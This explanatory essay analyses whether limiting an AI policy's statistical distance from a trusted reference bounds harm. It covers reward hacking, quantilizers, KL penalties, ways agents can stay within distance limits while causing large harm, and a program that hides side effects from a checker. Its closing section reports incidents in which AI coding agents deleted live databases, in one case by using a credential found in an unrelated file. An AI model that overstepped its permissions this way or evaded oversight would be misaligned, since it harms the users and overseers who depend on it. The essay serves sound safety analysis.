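# High-leverage actions and the limits of distance-based bounds on AI harm

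## How staying close to tested behaviour is meant to limit harm

AI developers can seldom write down everything they want from a system, so they train it on a measurable stand-in, such as a profit figure or the predicted approval of a human rater. A system that pursues the stand-in hard enough may do things that nobody wanted. One proposed safeguard keeps the flawed objective but requires the system's choices to stay statistically close to those of a person or an earlier system whose conduct people have observed and found acceptable. If the old conduct did little harm and the new conduct differs from it only slightly, the new conduct should do little more harm. For some definitions of "close", this has a short proof. The objection to the safeguard is that an agent might depart from tested behaviour in only a few high-leverage actions, single choices on which a great deal depends, and still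 bring about a very different outcome.

A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action an agent might take in each situation. A language model is a policy because it assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a text. The *reference policy* is the tested or trusted policy that designers keep the agent close to. It may be a model of how people act, or the same system before a round of training. The *proxy* is the measurable objective that the agent optimises in place of what its designers want.

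### Why a proxy that works can stop working

The economist Charles Goodhart remarked in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down once people use them for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind this. The mildest, called regressional, occurs whenever the proxy equals the goal plus some noise. Selecting for a high proxy value then partly selects for noise, so the result falls short of what the proxy suggested. If the noise is well-behaved, however, more selection still brings more of the goal.

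*Extremal Goodhart* is worse, because situations where the proxy takes an extreme value may differ in kind from the ordinary ones where people saw proxy and goal go together. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways this happens. In the first, the proxy rests on a simplified model that fits the ordinary range, as when an analyst fits a straight line or a low-degree polynomial because the higher-order terms are too small to notice there. Selecting for high proxy values then leads to the region where those terms dominate. In the second, the relationship itself changes at some boundary. For example, a wind gauge may read too low once the wind exceeds what it can tolerate, so a relation between measured wind and storm damage that is correct for moderate winds fails for strong ones. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that a heavy-tailed error, one whose extreme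 values become rare more slowly than exponentially, can also make the goal fall as the proxy rises among the top scores.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Their proxies were reward models, networks trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Because human judgements are expensive, they treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the true scores. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained proxies of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the labels. They optimised a language model against these proxies, either by reinforcement learning or by "best-of-n", which means drawing n answers and keeping the one with the highest proxy score. Under both methods, the true score rose and then fell while the proxy score kept rising. Gao and colleagues expect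 extremal Goodhart to account for most of the decline. For example, if longer answers are better throughout the proxy's training data, the proxy may reward length without limit, leading the optimised model to produce answers far longer than any in those data.

Staying close to a reference policy is meant to prevent this failure. According to *Embedded Agency* (2019), typical outputs avoid extremal Goodhart, but optimising too hard leads an agent away from them. In situations the reference policy often reaches, people have had the chance to check whether the proxy agrees with the goal.

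### Four measures of distance

How much protection this offers depends on how closeness is measured, which is usually in one of four ways. Suppose an agent can handle a request in the routine way or by a shortcut. The reference policy takes the shortcut 1% of the time, and the agent takes it 5%.

The *total variation* between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any one event. Here the event is "takes the shortcut", and the total variation is 0.05 − 0.01 = 0.04.

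*KL divergence* is the average log-ratio of the agent's probabilities to the reference's, weighted by the agent's probabilities. Using natural logarithms, it is 0.05 × ln(0.05/0.01) + 0.95 × ln(0.95/0.99), or about 0.041 nats.

*Chi-squared divergence* squares each difference in probability, divides it by the reference's probability and adds the results: 0.04²/0.01 + 0.04²/0.99, or about 0.16.

A *ratio cap* limits the factor by which any action's probability can increase relative to the reference policy. The shortcut's probability has increased fivefold, so a cap of 5 allows this agent and a cap of 4 excludes it.

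The measures give different results when the reference policy rarely takes the shortcut. Suppose it does so with probability 0.01%, and the agent raises that probability by the same four percentage points.

| Measure | Shortcut rises from 1% to 5% | Shortcut rises from 0.01% to 4.01% |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| KL divergence | 0.041 nats | 0.20 nats |
| Chi-squared divergence | 0.16 | 16 |
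| Largest probability ratio | 5 | 401 |

Total variation is the same in both cases. KL divergence grows only fivefold, because it depends on the logarithm of the ratio, while chi-squared grows a hundredfold. If the reference never took the shortcut, every measure except total variation would be infinite.

KL divergence also depends on direction. The reference chooses between two actions and takes the shortcut 1% of the time. If an agent never takes the shortcut, its KL divergence from the reference is only 0.01 nats, but the reference's divergence from the agent is infinite.

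### From distance to expected loss

The basic guarantee links total variation to harm. Suppose every action a has a loss L(a) somewhere between a lowest value m and a highest value M, and write P(a) and Q(a) for its probability under the reference policy and under the agent. The change in expected loss is the sum, over all actions, of (Q(a) − P(a)) × L(a). Both sets of probabilities add up to 1, so the differences between them add up to 0, and subtracting m from every loss leaves the sum as it was. Now strike out every action that the agent takes less often than the reference does. Those terms are zero or negative, so striking them out cannot lower the total. The remaining actions are those that gained probability. Their gains add up to the total variation, and no action among them can contribute more than M − m per unit of probability gained. Therefore:

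change in expected loss ≤ (M − m) × total variation

If the routine way in the example costs nothing and the shortcut costs $1,000, the reference's expected loss is $10 and the agent's is $50. The $40 increase is exactly the range times the total variation ($1,000 × 0.04), so no tighter bound is possible from those two quantities alone. The same derivation covers longer tasks if P and Q are probabilities of whole trajectories (the sequence of situations and actions in one run) or occupancy measures (the share of time a policy spends in each situation).

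Total variation is hard to compute for a system that writes text, because there are too many possible outputs to list. KL divergence is easier to estimate because it is an average over the agent's own outputs. By Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, total variation is at most the square root of half the KL divergence.

If the KL divergence between the agent and the reference is 0.02 nats, half of that is 0.01, and the square root of 0.01 is 0.1. The bound multiplies this number by the range of possible losses. If losses run from $0 to $1,000, the agent's expected loss exceeds the reference's by at most $100. If they run to $1 billion, the bound allows an excess of up to $100 million. Staying closer to the reference can't easily make up for higher stakes, because the KL divergence enters the bound under a square root. To bring the billion-dollar case back to $100,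 designers would have to shrink the divergence from 0.02 nats to 0.00000000000002.

A budget of 0.02 nats is already very strict by the standards of language-model training. Total variation can never exceed 1, so Pinsker's inequality gives no useful bound once the KL divergence reaches 2 nats. Best-of-n sampling has a divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n, which passes 2 nats at about n = 20. Gao and colleagues ran it up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats. A developer may still find by experiment that a model behaves well at such distances, but this inequality no longer guarantees it.

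### Quantilizers

In 2016 Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a design that uses a ratio cap instead. A *quantilizer* ranks the actions that the reference policy might take by their proxy value, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one of those at random in proportion to their reference probabilities. With q = 1 it imitates the reference, and as q shrinks towards zero it approaches a maximiser that chooses the best-scoring action the reference could take.

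A quantilizer's expected cost is at most 1/q times the reference's, provided that no action has a negative cost. The actions it keeps make up a fraction q of the reference's probability, so scaling them up to a total of 1 makes each 1/q times likelier. Expected cost is the sum of each action's cost times its probability, so it rises by at most the same factor. The bound holds even if designers do not know the cost function. MIRI's *New paper*, the institute's announcement of Taylor's work, states that a 0.1-quantilizer's expected cost is at most 10 times the reference's, and a 0.01-quantilizer's at most 100 times.

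Suppose a reference policy chooses with equal probability among 1,000 plans, one of which has a hidden flaw that costs $10,000. Suppose also the worst case, in which the flawed plan has the highest proxy score. The reference policy's expected cost is $10. A maximiser always picks the flawed plan, at a cost of $10,000. A 0.1-quantilizer picks at random among the 100 best-scoring plans, so it picks the flawed one 1% of the time and has an expected cost of $100, which is exactly the limit.

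This quantilizer is far from the reference in total variation. It never takes 900 of the 1,000 plans, so the total variation is 0.9, and the KL divergence is ln 10, about 2.3 nats. The range-times-distance bound would allow the expected cost to rise by $9,000. An agent that follows the reference nine times out of ten and otherwise takes the top-scoring plan has a total variation from the reference of only 0.1 and a KL divergence of about 0.37 nats, yet its expected cost is $1,009, ten times the quantilizer's. The ratio cap gives better protection here because it limits expected harm to a multiple of the reference policy's own, whereas the total variation bound scales with the worst harm possible. A ratio cap therefore gives little protection if the reference's own expected cost is large, since it allows up to ten times that cost.

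Taylor also proved that the quantilizer is optimal when designers know only that the cost is never negative and that the reference policy incurs little of it on average. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) restates the result in terms of guaranteed performance. Let the reference's expected hidden cost be at most k, and let 1/q be the largest ratio, over all actions, of the new policy's probability to the reference's. The designers can't rule out that the whole hidden cost comes from the action with the largest ratio, in which case the policy's expected cost could be as high as k/q. Since this worst case depends only on the largest ratio, the designers may as well multiply the probability of every top-scoring action by 1/q and drop the other actions, which gives a quantilizer. Its guaranteed performance is its expected proxy value minus k/q. A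 policy that gives any probability to an action the reference never takes has no guarantee, because that action's cost could be arbitrarily high.

The guarantee depends heavily on the condition that the hidden part of an action's value can be a harm but never a benefit. Carey shows that if it can be either, with no limit on size, only exact imitation keeps a guarantee. This is because ordinary conduct may combine large hidden harms with equally large hidden benefits, and a quantilizer could concentrate on the harmful actions and lose the benefits that offset them. MIRI acknowledges in its announcement that quantilizers do poorly where ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low value, and in repeated games.

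Carey tested quantilizers on three simple control tasks and games, each with a deliberately flawed proxy, and trained both the quantilizers and plain imitators on recorded human play. In one task, a car had to climb out of a valley to a finishing line, and the proxy was how far to the right it stood. A conventional reinforcement learner parked on the right-hand hill. In another, the proxy for a hopping robot was how far it leaned forward, and the learner leaned until it fell over. Quantilizers beat the conventional learners on the true objective in all three tasks. Compared with plain imitation, a 0.01-quantilizer did substantially better with the hopping robot, but quantilizers did somewhat worse with the car and in a pinball game, the only task to which the theoretical guarantee applied. The paper's abstract reports that quantilization outperforms the baselines, which is more favourable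 than these results. The results don't contradict the theorem, because the trained networks only approximated a quantilizer, but developers would have to use approximations too.

### KL penalties in language-model training

Developers often train language models to stay close to a reference policy, though less strictly than the theorems require. In reinforcement learning on human preferences, they commonly subtract from the reward a coefficient β times the KL divergence from the model as it was before that training. This penalty does not cap the divergence, so the model can move any distance from the reference if the gain in reward outweighs the penalty.

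In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the true score at any given KL divergence was about the same with the penalty as without it, so the penalty acted like stopping training early. They warn that this result may depend heavily on the training settings. They also caution against treating KL divergence as a general measure of how hard a system has optimised. Reinforcement learning produced a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n for comparable gains, and they think a very small but well-aimed change could substantially alter a model's behaviour while increasing KL divergence only slightly.

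Some newer training methods have shrunk or dropped the penalty, at least for models that learn to reason on problems with checkable answers. *ARMOR* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares several of these methods and describes minimal penalties as the usual practice. DAPO, a 2025 refinement of the 2024 method GRPO, removes GRPO's KL penalty. DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model from 2025, used a penalty coefficient of 0.001.

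A coefficient of that size guarantees little. Suppose the reward for an answer lies between 0 and 1, and the KL divergence is measured over the whole answer. If a trained model does at least as well as the reference on reward minus penalty, its penalty is at most its gain in reward, which is at most 1, so its KL divergence is at most 1/β. With β = 0.001, that allows 1,000 nats, but Pinsker's inequality gives no useful bound on total variation from 2 nats upward. Even β = 1 allows 1 nat, at which the inequality only limits total variation to about 0.7.

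Huang and colleagues also tried stronger penalties. They trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model with DAPO until its accuracy on held-out competition problems was about to decline, then continued with penalties of different sizes. Coefficients of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 only delayed the decline. A coefficient of 1 prevented it, but the model also stopped improving. They attribute the failure of the smaller penalties to the direction of the KL divergence. In this direction, the divergence penalises a model for giving answers that the reference would rarely give, but hardly penalises it for abandoning most of the reference's methods and keeping a few shortcuts. These experiments measured accuracy in mathematics, not harm, but they give developers a practical reason to keep the penalty small.

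GRPO and DAPO retain another restraint, called clipping, which removes the incentive to change the probability of any piece of text by more than a set proportion in one update. Clipping compares the model only with its state just before the update, so many small changes can still add up to a large one. The reference for the KL penalty can move as well. Huang and colleagues measured distance from the best version of the model so far, because penalising distance from the original model led to rapid deterioration. Their own method periodically resets the reference to the current model. Moving the reference in this way keeps each stage of training close to the one before, but sets no fixed limit on the distance from the model that people first tested.

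## The argument from high-leverage actions, and two meanings of a small change

Developers could set a stricter limit than the loose penalties now common in training, but if the argument from high-leverage actions succeeds, strictness alone would not be enough. Writers on AI safety have put forward the parts of this argument separately, and the reconstruction below joins them.

1. In some environments, outcomes depend on small details of what an agent does.
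2. A capable agent can find those details.
3. An agent that acts on them behaves in a way that is almost indistinguishable, statistically, from the reference policy.
4. A limit on distance from the reference policy therefore permits drastic outcomes.

The argument's conclusion is that designers should measure and limit the effects of an agent's actions, rather than how far its behaviour departs from the reference.

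Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan come closest to stating the whole argument in *Preventing Reward Hacking with Occupancy Measure Regularization* (2024). They imagine an autonomous car on a coastal road beside a steep cliff. The reference policy drives slowly and stays on the road, while the proxy rewards a quick arrival. Even a slight rise in the probability of a sharp turn towards the cliff can lead to disaster. To prevent this by limiting the distance between the car's choices and the reference policy's, designers would have to set the limit so low that the car could hardly improve on the reference policy.

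In *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal*, an essay with replies from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky considers an AI system that imitates a person imperfectly. If "near to the person" means only that the outputs are numerically close, he expects the imitation to quickly become unsafe once something intelligent chooses the small deviations for their effect. *how load bearing is kl divergence from a known good base*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that training should minimise changes in the distribution over outcomes rather than over actions.

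The post still recommends a small distance, but between outcomes, and Laidlaw and colleagues recommend a distance between occupancy measures, so neither goes quite as far as the conclusion above. Someone could accept all four premises for one kind of distance and respond by choosing another.

### Leverage

Premise 1 needs a measure of how much depends on a single decision. Take one decision, and hold fixed everything that happened before it. For each action y open to the agent, let U(y) be the expected value of what follows if the agent takes y now and then acts well at every later decision. The *leverage* of the decision is the gap between the best and the worst of these values:

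leverage = max U(y) − min U(y)

Assuming good conduct after each decision assigns each loss to the decision that causes it. Suppose an agent opens a customer database and then deletes it. If U took into account what the agent itself does later, opening the database would look catastrophic, even though it can be done safely. Under the definition, deleting the database is the high-leverage action. Some alignment researchers call a setting low-stakes when leverage is small enough that an agent can do little damage before its developers retrain it.

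Leverage depends on the situation and the available actions, not on the agent's skill or aims. Any agent with permission to delete a database faces high leverage at every command it types, but deleting the database is not a small detail. Premise 1 therefore claims both that leverage is high and that actions with very different values can look almost alike. Premise 2 concerns the agent's ability to tell such actions apart. That ability does not give the agent a reason to choose the harmful action unless the proxy rewards it, or at least fails to penalise it.

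High leverage differs from irreversibility. Deleting a file that nobody will ever need is irreversible but has almost no leverage. A mistaken trade may be easy to reverse but still lose $10 million in the hour before anyone reverses it. The definition of high leverage assumes that the agent acts well after the action, so it counts only the harm that later correction cannot prevent.

Leverage is also different from scale. Suppose a chatbot answers a million people, and each wrong answer costs the recipient $1. The chatbot makes a million decisions with a leverage of $1 each. Now suppose an agent writes one line of code that a company installs on a million devices, and a mistake in the line costs $1 per device. That is one decision with a leverage of $1 million. With an error rate of 1%, the expected loss is $10,000 in both cases. If the chatbot's errors are independent, its total loss will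 almost certainly be close to $10,000, and someone who sees the early complaints can stop the chatbot. The line of code has a 99% chance of causing no loss and a 1% chance of causing a $1 million loss.

### Small edits and small changes in probability

Premise 3 assumes that a small detail of action implies a small distance between distributions, but these are different quantities. A small *edit* changes one action slightly, for example by altering one character in a program, one word in a letter or the angle of a steering wheel. A small *change in probabilities* means that the agent chooses each option nearly as often as the reference does, even if the options are very different from one another. Laidlaw and colleagues' car is an example of the second kind, because the sharp turn is a large movement whose probability rises only slightly.

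Suppose the reference policy is a human programmer who writes a comparison that makes a bank's software refuse any withdrawal larger than the customer's balance. Once in 1,000 times, the programmer types "less than" instead of "greater than", and the error costs the bank $50,000 before someone notices. The reference's expected loss is therefore $50. The table compares this programmer with two agents, one that always types the wrong sign and one that does so 1% of the time.

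| Measure | Always types the wrong sign | Types the wrong sign 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the edit | 1 character | 1 character |
| Total variation | 0.999 | 0.009 |
| KL divergence | 6.9 nats | 0.014 nats |
| Chi-squared divergence | 999 | 0.081 |
| Largest probability ratio | 1,000 | 10 |
| Expected loss | $50,000 | $500 |

For the agent that always errs, the KL divergence is ln(1/0.001), or 6.9 nats. For the agent that errs 1% of the time, it is 0.01 × ln(0.01/0.001) + 0.99 × ln(0.99/0.999), or about 0.014 nats. None of the four measures of distance depends on how many characters change. An agent that reliably makes a one-character mistake that the reference rarely makes is very far from the reference, so the small size of the edit doesn't support premise 3. The agent that errs 1% of the time is close to the reference in total variation and KL divergence, but it is ten times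 as likely to make the mistake, so a ratio cap of 5 would exclude it.

KL divergence also measures how easily an observer who knows both policies could tell which one the agent is following. It is the average amount that each of the agent's choices adds to the log odds in favour of its actual policy. A single wrong sign multiplies the odds in favour of the agent that always errs by 1,000. For the 1% agent, at 0.014 nats per choice, the same increase in the odds would take about 490 comparisons on average. In *Challenges*, Yudkowsky considers a much smaller shift, in which a predictor of human messages moves 0.0001% of probability from what people would really write to messages of its own choosing. By his estimate, testing it against real messages would take about seven million samples to reach odds of 1,000 to 1, and twice as many if there were a million such predictors and some could get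 lucky. Christiano replied that, under plausible assumptions, a better method could probably do it with a few samples per bad predictor.

How far a small edit moves an agent from the reference depends on how much the reference varies in the behavior being edited. Suppose the reference driver's steering angle at a certain bend is normally distributed, and an agent steers with the same spread but with its average shifted by one degree. The KL divergence is the square of the shift divided by twice the square of the standard deviation. If the standard deviation is 2 degrees, the divergence is 0.125 nats. If it is 0.1 degrees, the divergence is 50 nats. The same one-degree shift is therefore much easier to notice when the reference driver steers consistently.

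Large edits can also leave the distance at zero. A programmer who does the same task twice may write two programs that share hardly a line, even though the programmer's policy has not changed. A large distance may also change nothing that matters. If an agent gives every variable a name the reference would never use, its KL divergence from the reference is infinite, even if all its programs run identically to the reference's.

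Arbital's *Against mimicry*, an essay from Christiano's blog, gives an example in which the behaviour closest to the reference is the worst one available. A person stacks blocks in about three seconds 95% of the time and knocks the pile over the other 5%. A robot can also stack them, but it needs ten seconds. A robot that minimised its KL divergence from the person would fail every time. Always failing gives a divergence of ln(1/0.05), about 3 nats, whereas always stacking slowly gives an infinite divergence because the person never stacks slowly.

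A similar confusion between edits and probabilities can arise about the learning process. *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) discusses the worry that an AI system trained to imitate people might come to act in dangerously optimal ways. One reason for the worry is that "achieve the goal as a human would" and "achieve the goal optimally" are nearly the same description, so a learner might slip from one to the other. Cohen and Hutter answer that training scores an explanation by how well it predicts the data, not by how closely it resembles a good explanation. They expect an advanced learner to make a short edit if doing so improves its predictions.

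### How outcomes inherit the distance between trajectories

Depending on the environment, a one-character difference between two actions may lead to bankruptcy. Under certain conditions, however, the *data-processing inequality* rules out two nearly identical distributions of behavior leading to very different distributions of outcomes.

Let P(τ) and Q(τ) be the probabilities of a trajectory τ under the reference policy and the agent's policy. Let K(o|τ) be the probability that outcome o follows trajectory τ. Assume that K is the same for both policies, so that the choice of policy affects the outcome only through the trajectory. The proof for total variation then takes five steps.

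1. Under the reference, the probability of an outcome o is the sum, over all trajectories, of P(τ) × K(o|τ). Under the agent it is the same sum with Q in place of P.
2. The two probabilities of o therefore differ by the sum of (Q(τ) − P(τ)) × K(o|τ).
3. Some terms are positive and others negative, so they may partly cancel. Replacing each difference by its absolute value stops the cancelling and can only make the total larger. The gap is thus at most the sum of |Q(τ) − P(τ)| × K(o|τ).
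4. Now add up the gaps for all outcomes. Some outcome must follow each trajectory, so K(o|τ) adds up to 1 for every τ. The gaps therefore total at most the sum of |Q(τ) − P(τ)| over all trajectories.
5. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences, because probability gained in some places must equal probability lost in others. Halving both sides gives:

total variation between outcomes ≤ total variation between trajectories

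*Fail-Safe Adversarial Generative Imitation Learning* (2022) uses the same step of removing the signs to show that dropping the actions from two records of situations and actions can't increase the distance between them. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) gives the general result that throwing away part of an observation can't increase any f-divergence, a family of distances that includes total variation, KL divergence and chi-squared divergence. A cap on the probability ratio also carries over from trajectories to outcomes. If no trajectory is more than ten times likelier under the agent, then no outcome is, because the probability of an outcome is a weighted sum of the probabilities of the trajectories that lead to it.

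In the bank example, suppose that software tests catch 90% of wrong signs, whoever wrote the code. A faulty program then reaches customers 0.01% of the time when the reference writes the comparison, and 0.1% of the time when the 1% agent writes it. The tests reduce the total variation from 0.009 to 0.0009 and the KL divergence from 0.014 nats to 0.0014, but a fault is still ten times as likely with the agent as with the reference. Without tests, neither distance would change. A more fragile banking system could make each fault more expensive, but it could not raise either distance above its starting value.

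The inequality does not depend on how good or bad the outcomes are. Their value affects the basic guarantee only through the range of possible losses, which multiplies the total variation. Laidlaw and colleagues prove a version of that guarantee for occupancy measures, though their bound is twice as large as it needs to be.

Cohen and Hutter use the same idea informally. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, so an imitator that did so would be easy to tell apart from any human. They infer that an advanced imitator, which by assumption imitates people well, would probably not gain such control.

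An agent can't reliably cause an outcome that the reference almost never causes and still stay close to the reference over whole trajectories. Suppose the reference has a one-in-a-million chance of causing some disaster, and the agent has a 90% chance. The total variation distance between their behaviours must then be at least 0.899999, however small the edits that cause the disaster. The KL divergence must be at least 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.000001) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.999999), or about 12.1 nats.

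This refutes the broadest reading of premise 3, but it is only limited reassurance about current practice. A training penalty as weak as DeepSeek-R1's could allow up to 1,000 nats over one answer, so an agent could become almost certain to cause the disaster while staying far below that limit.

### Conditions on the inequality

The comparison has to cover every channel through which the agent affects the world. Yudkowsky describes a program that solves a Rubik's Cube correctly while also manipulating the computer's memory to send mobile-phone signals. A checker who looks only at the solutions will find no difference between this program and an honest one. If the checker's record omits the signals, a small distance measured from that record does not limit their effects.

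For the same reason, an imitation that people cannot tell from the original may still be far from it. A person's verdict on an output is a processed version of that output, so by the data-processing inequality, the distance between two sets of verdicts is at most the distance between the outputs. Matching verdicts therefore put no upper limit on how much the outputs differ. Yudkowsky reaches a similar view by comparing kinds of imperfect imitation. He would largely trust an imitation he knew to be exactly like Christiano except five IQ points less intelligent. But he thinks an imitation that merely passes for human in conversation would provide no protection against any harm that a human can't detect.

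Both policies must also face the same environment, with the same mix of starting situations. *Adversarial Imitation Learning from Visual Observations using Latent Information* (2023) states part of this condition, that the probability of the next situation depends on the current situation and action, and not on the policy that chose the action. Under this assumption, including the next situation in the comparison adds no total variation. The inequality compares the agent with what the reference would do in the agent's present environment. The reference's behavior in tests five years ago may be a poor guide to that.

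The condition fails when people react to the policy itself. Suppose a bank replaces a policy that honours every withdrawal with one that does the same in normal times but freezes accounts during a panic. Without outside interference, the chance of a panic in any year is one in 1,000. If depositors don't know about the change, the total variation distance between a year under the new policy and a year under the old one is at most 0.001. If they can read the new policy, many may rush to withdraw their money for fear of a later freeze, and cause a panic. The bank has not yet done anything that it would not have done under the old policy. But the depositors are responding to what it *would* do, so K is no longer the same for both policies and the proof fails.

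Designers could restore the inequality by including the policy's publication in the trajectory. But then the old and new trajectories differ from the moment of publication, so the distance between them is no longer small enough to reassure the designers. The problem could arise wherever customers, rivals or attackers can inspect an agent or learn how it behaves in unusual cases.

### Four forms that remain

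With a fixed environment and a full record, premise 3 should be stated more exactly as the claim that an agent can satisfy its designers' actual limit, by the measure they use, while expected harm rises greatly. This can still happen because the stakes are huge, the designers count distance per step or average it over situations, or the reference is permissive.

When the stakes are huge, a small increase in the probability of an error can greatly increase the expected loss. If the wrong sign caused a software failure that cost $50 billion, the expected loss would be $450 million higher with the agent that errs 1% of the time than with the programmer. The agent's KL divergence from the programmer would still be 0.014 nats. This version of the argument applies even to a clumsy agent that makes slightly more mistakes and doesn't search for decisive details.

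Small differences at each step can add up to a large difference over a whole task. Suppose a program contains 100 comparisons, and an error in any one of them causes a failure. The reference's chance of making at least one error is about 9.5%, and the 1% agent's is about 63%. Each comparison contributes 0.014 nats, for a total of 1.4. *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (2019) shows that for distances such as total variation, the distance between trajectories is at most the sum of the expected distances between individual choices in the situations that the agent reaches. The proof switches from one policy to the other one step at a time and adds up the gaps. With a fixed per-step limit, the bound on the total therefore grows in proportion to the length of the task.

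Laidlaw and colleagues prove that, however small the permitted average KL divergence per step, there is some environment in which a policy within the limit loses almost the entire possible range of reward. The safe policy in that environment is also so far from the best one that no strict limit would permit the best. In their simulation of insulin dosing, small shifts in dose similarly accumulate into dangerous glucose levels. A commenter on the LessWrong post on KL divergence has a similar intuition about language models. The commenter suggests that the penalty keeps each sentence natural but hardly restrains long-term plans, so a model could write fluent paragraphs that lead up to blatant exploitation of its reward.

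An agent can have a low average KL divergence across situations even if its behaviour changes completely in one of them. Suppose an agent matches the reference programmer in 9,999 situations out of 10,000, and always types the wrong sign in the remaining one. Its average KL divergence is 6.9/10,000, or about 0.0007 nats. As long as the situation stays that rare, the agent adds less than one fault per 10,000 programs. The low average is not reassuring if a fault in that situation would be extremely harmful, or if the situation becomes common after deployment. An attacker who knows about the situation could make it common.

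A permissive reference gives harmful actions a higher probability, so an agent can take them with less KL divergence from the reference. For an agent that always takes a certain action, the divergence is 6.9 nats if the reference takes it once in 1,000 times, but only 0.7 nats if the reference takes it half the time. In language-model training, the reference is usually a model that predicts human text, and it may be more permissive than the people it learned from. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* argues that in unfamiliar situations, a Bayesian predictor, which spreads its belief over many explanations of the data, gives some probability to actions that the trusted person would be unlikely to take. An agent trained by reinforcement learning can take these actions while staying close to the predictor. The limit therefore keeps the agent close to a prediction of the trusted person's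 behavior, and that prediction is most permissive where people have the least experience of how that person would act.

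## Small acts with large effects in software, finance and persuasion

Premise 1 of the argument was that outcomes sometimes depend on small details of what an agent does, and premise 2 was that a capable agent can find those details. Both are claims about the world, so invented examples can't settle them. Accidents in software and finance are mainly evidence about premise 1. Investigators have documented several closely enough to show what the act was, how ordinary it was for whoever did it, and how much of the damage came from later mistakes.

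### Software

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs deep inside Windows. Between full releases, the company sends its customers' computers small configuration files that describe new signs of attack. On 19 July 2024, one such file crashed about 8.5 million machines and disrupted airlines, hospitals, hotels and supermarkets, according to Techzine's *One expected input field too many was reason for Crowdstrike BSOD*.

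CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a miscount by one. In February 2024 the company introduced a new type of attack pattern with 21 fields to compare against activity on the computer, but the code that supplied values to the comparison program provided only 20. For five months this made no difference. Every pattern of the new type had a wildcard, a symbol that matches anything, in the 21st field, so the program never looked for the missing value. One of the patterns sent on 19 July had a specific criterion in that field. The program looked for a 21st value, read memory beyond the end of its list, and crashed Windows.

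CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024) describes the file's release as part of the company's regular operations. Several earlier files of the same type had worked, but neither they nor the 12 automated test cases had used the 21st field. Whether the release was close to tested behaviour therefore depends on how finely one describes it. The release is no different from earlier ones if the record shows only that CrowdStrike sent a configuration file, but if the record includes the contents of the 21st field, CrowdStrike did something it had never done before, and the KL divergence from its past conduct is infinite. A record that detailed would also flag many harmless changes, because new attack patterns are written to describe things that earlier ones did not.

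CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many of the crashed machines crashed again when restarted, and people had to repair them by hand. By 29 July, the number of Windows machines online was back to about 99% of its level before the update. The company now sends new files to a few machines first.

On 24 April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car-rental firms use to manage bookings and payments. The company's founder, Jer Crane, identifies the agent in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* as the programming tool Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a separate copy of the system used for testing, when it encountered a mismatch in its login credentials. It searched for other credentials and found an access token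 in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and didn't know that it could also be used to delete data. The agent used it to send a one-line request to Railway, the company that hosted the database, which was deleted within nine seconds.

The request was an ordinary one for Railway's systems. Writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab explains that they honoured it as they would have if an automated script had sent it. But nobody had asked the agent to delete anything. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent produced a text saying it had guessed that the deletion would affect only the staging copy. A language model's account of its own earlier action is weak evidence of what caused that action, but nothing else in the record suggests an attempt to do damage.

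The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars from firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane believed the newer backups had disappeared with the database, so he restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day rebuilding the rest of the data from payment histories, calendars and emails. Railway had kept other backups off-site and later recovered all the data. The deletion therefore had less leverage than it seemed to that weekend, because leverage includes only the harm that a good response can't undo.

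Railway then reduced the leverage further by making more deletions reversible. Customers who deleted data through its website could already undo the deletion for 48 hours, and *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) reports that Railway extended this grace period to deletions by program. The same command from the same agent would now do much less damage. A law professor had similar protection when he asked Claude to update page numbers in lecture notes. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reports that Claude deleted the syllabus and a year of notes, but the professor recovered the files from Dropbox.

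An accident involving the engineer Alexey Grigorev and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, comes closer to what premise 1 describes than simply deleting a database, which takes a short command but is hardly a small detail. Fortune (2026) reports that a small setup mistake on a new laptop left the automation unable to tell Grigorev's live system from duplicates that were safe to delete. *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, which Grigorev wrote as alexeyondata, describes how the agent ran a command in Terraform, a tool that creates and removes cloud resources, and wiped out the platform that hosted his online courses. Amazon's support staff helped him restore the data. Had the laptop been set up correctly, the same clean-up would have removed only the duplicates. As with CrowdStrike's file, someone who inspected only the final act would have had little reason to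 stop it.

Amazon disputes that AI was to blame for an outage in December 2025. The Financial Times reported, according to Reuters, that Amazon's coding agent Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", interrupting a service for 13 hours. Amazon attributes the interruption to a misconfigured role, a mistake that it says could happen with any developer tool or with manual work. It also says that the outage affected only one service in one of its 39 regions and that no customers enquired about it. Two people must normally approve Kiro's changes, but Gizmodo's *Amazon Reportedly Pins the Blame for AI-Caused Outage on Humans* notes that the engineer working with it reportedly had broader permissions. If Amazon is right, the leverage came from the permissions, regardless of whether a person or an AI used them. That supports premise 1 but provides no evidence about an agent's skill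 at finding decisive details.

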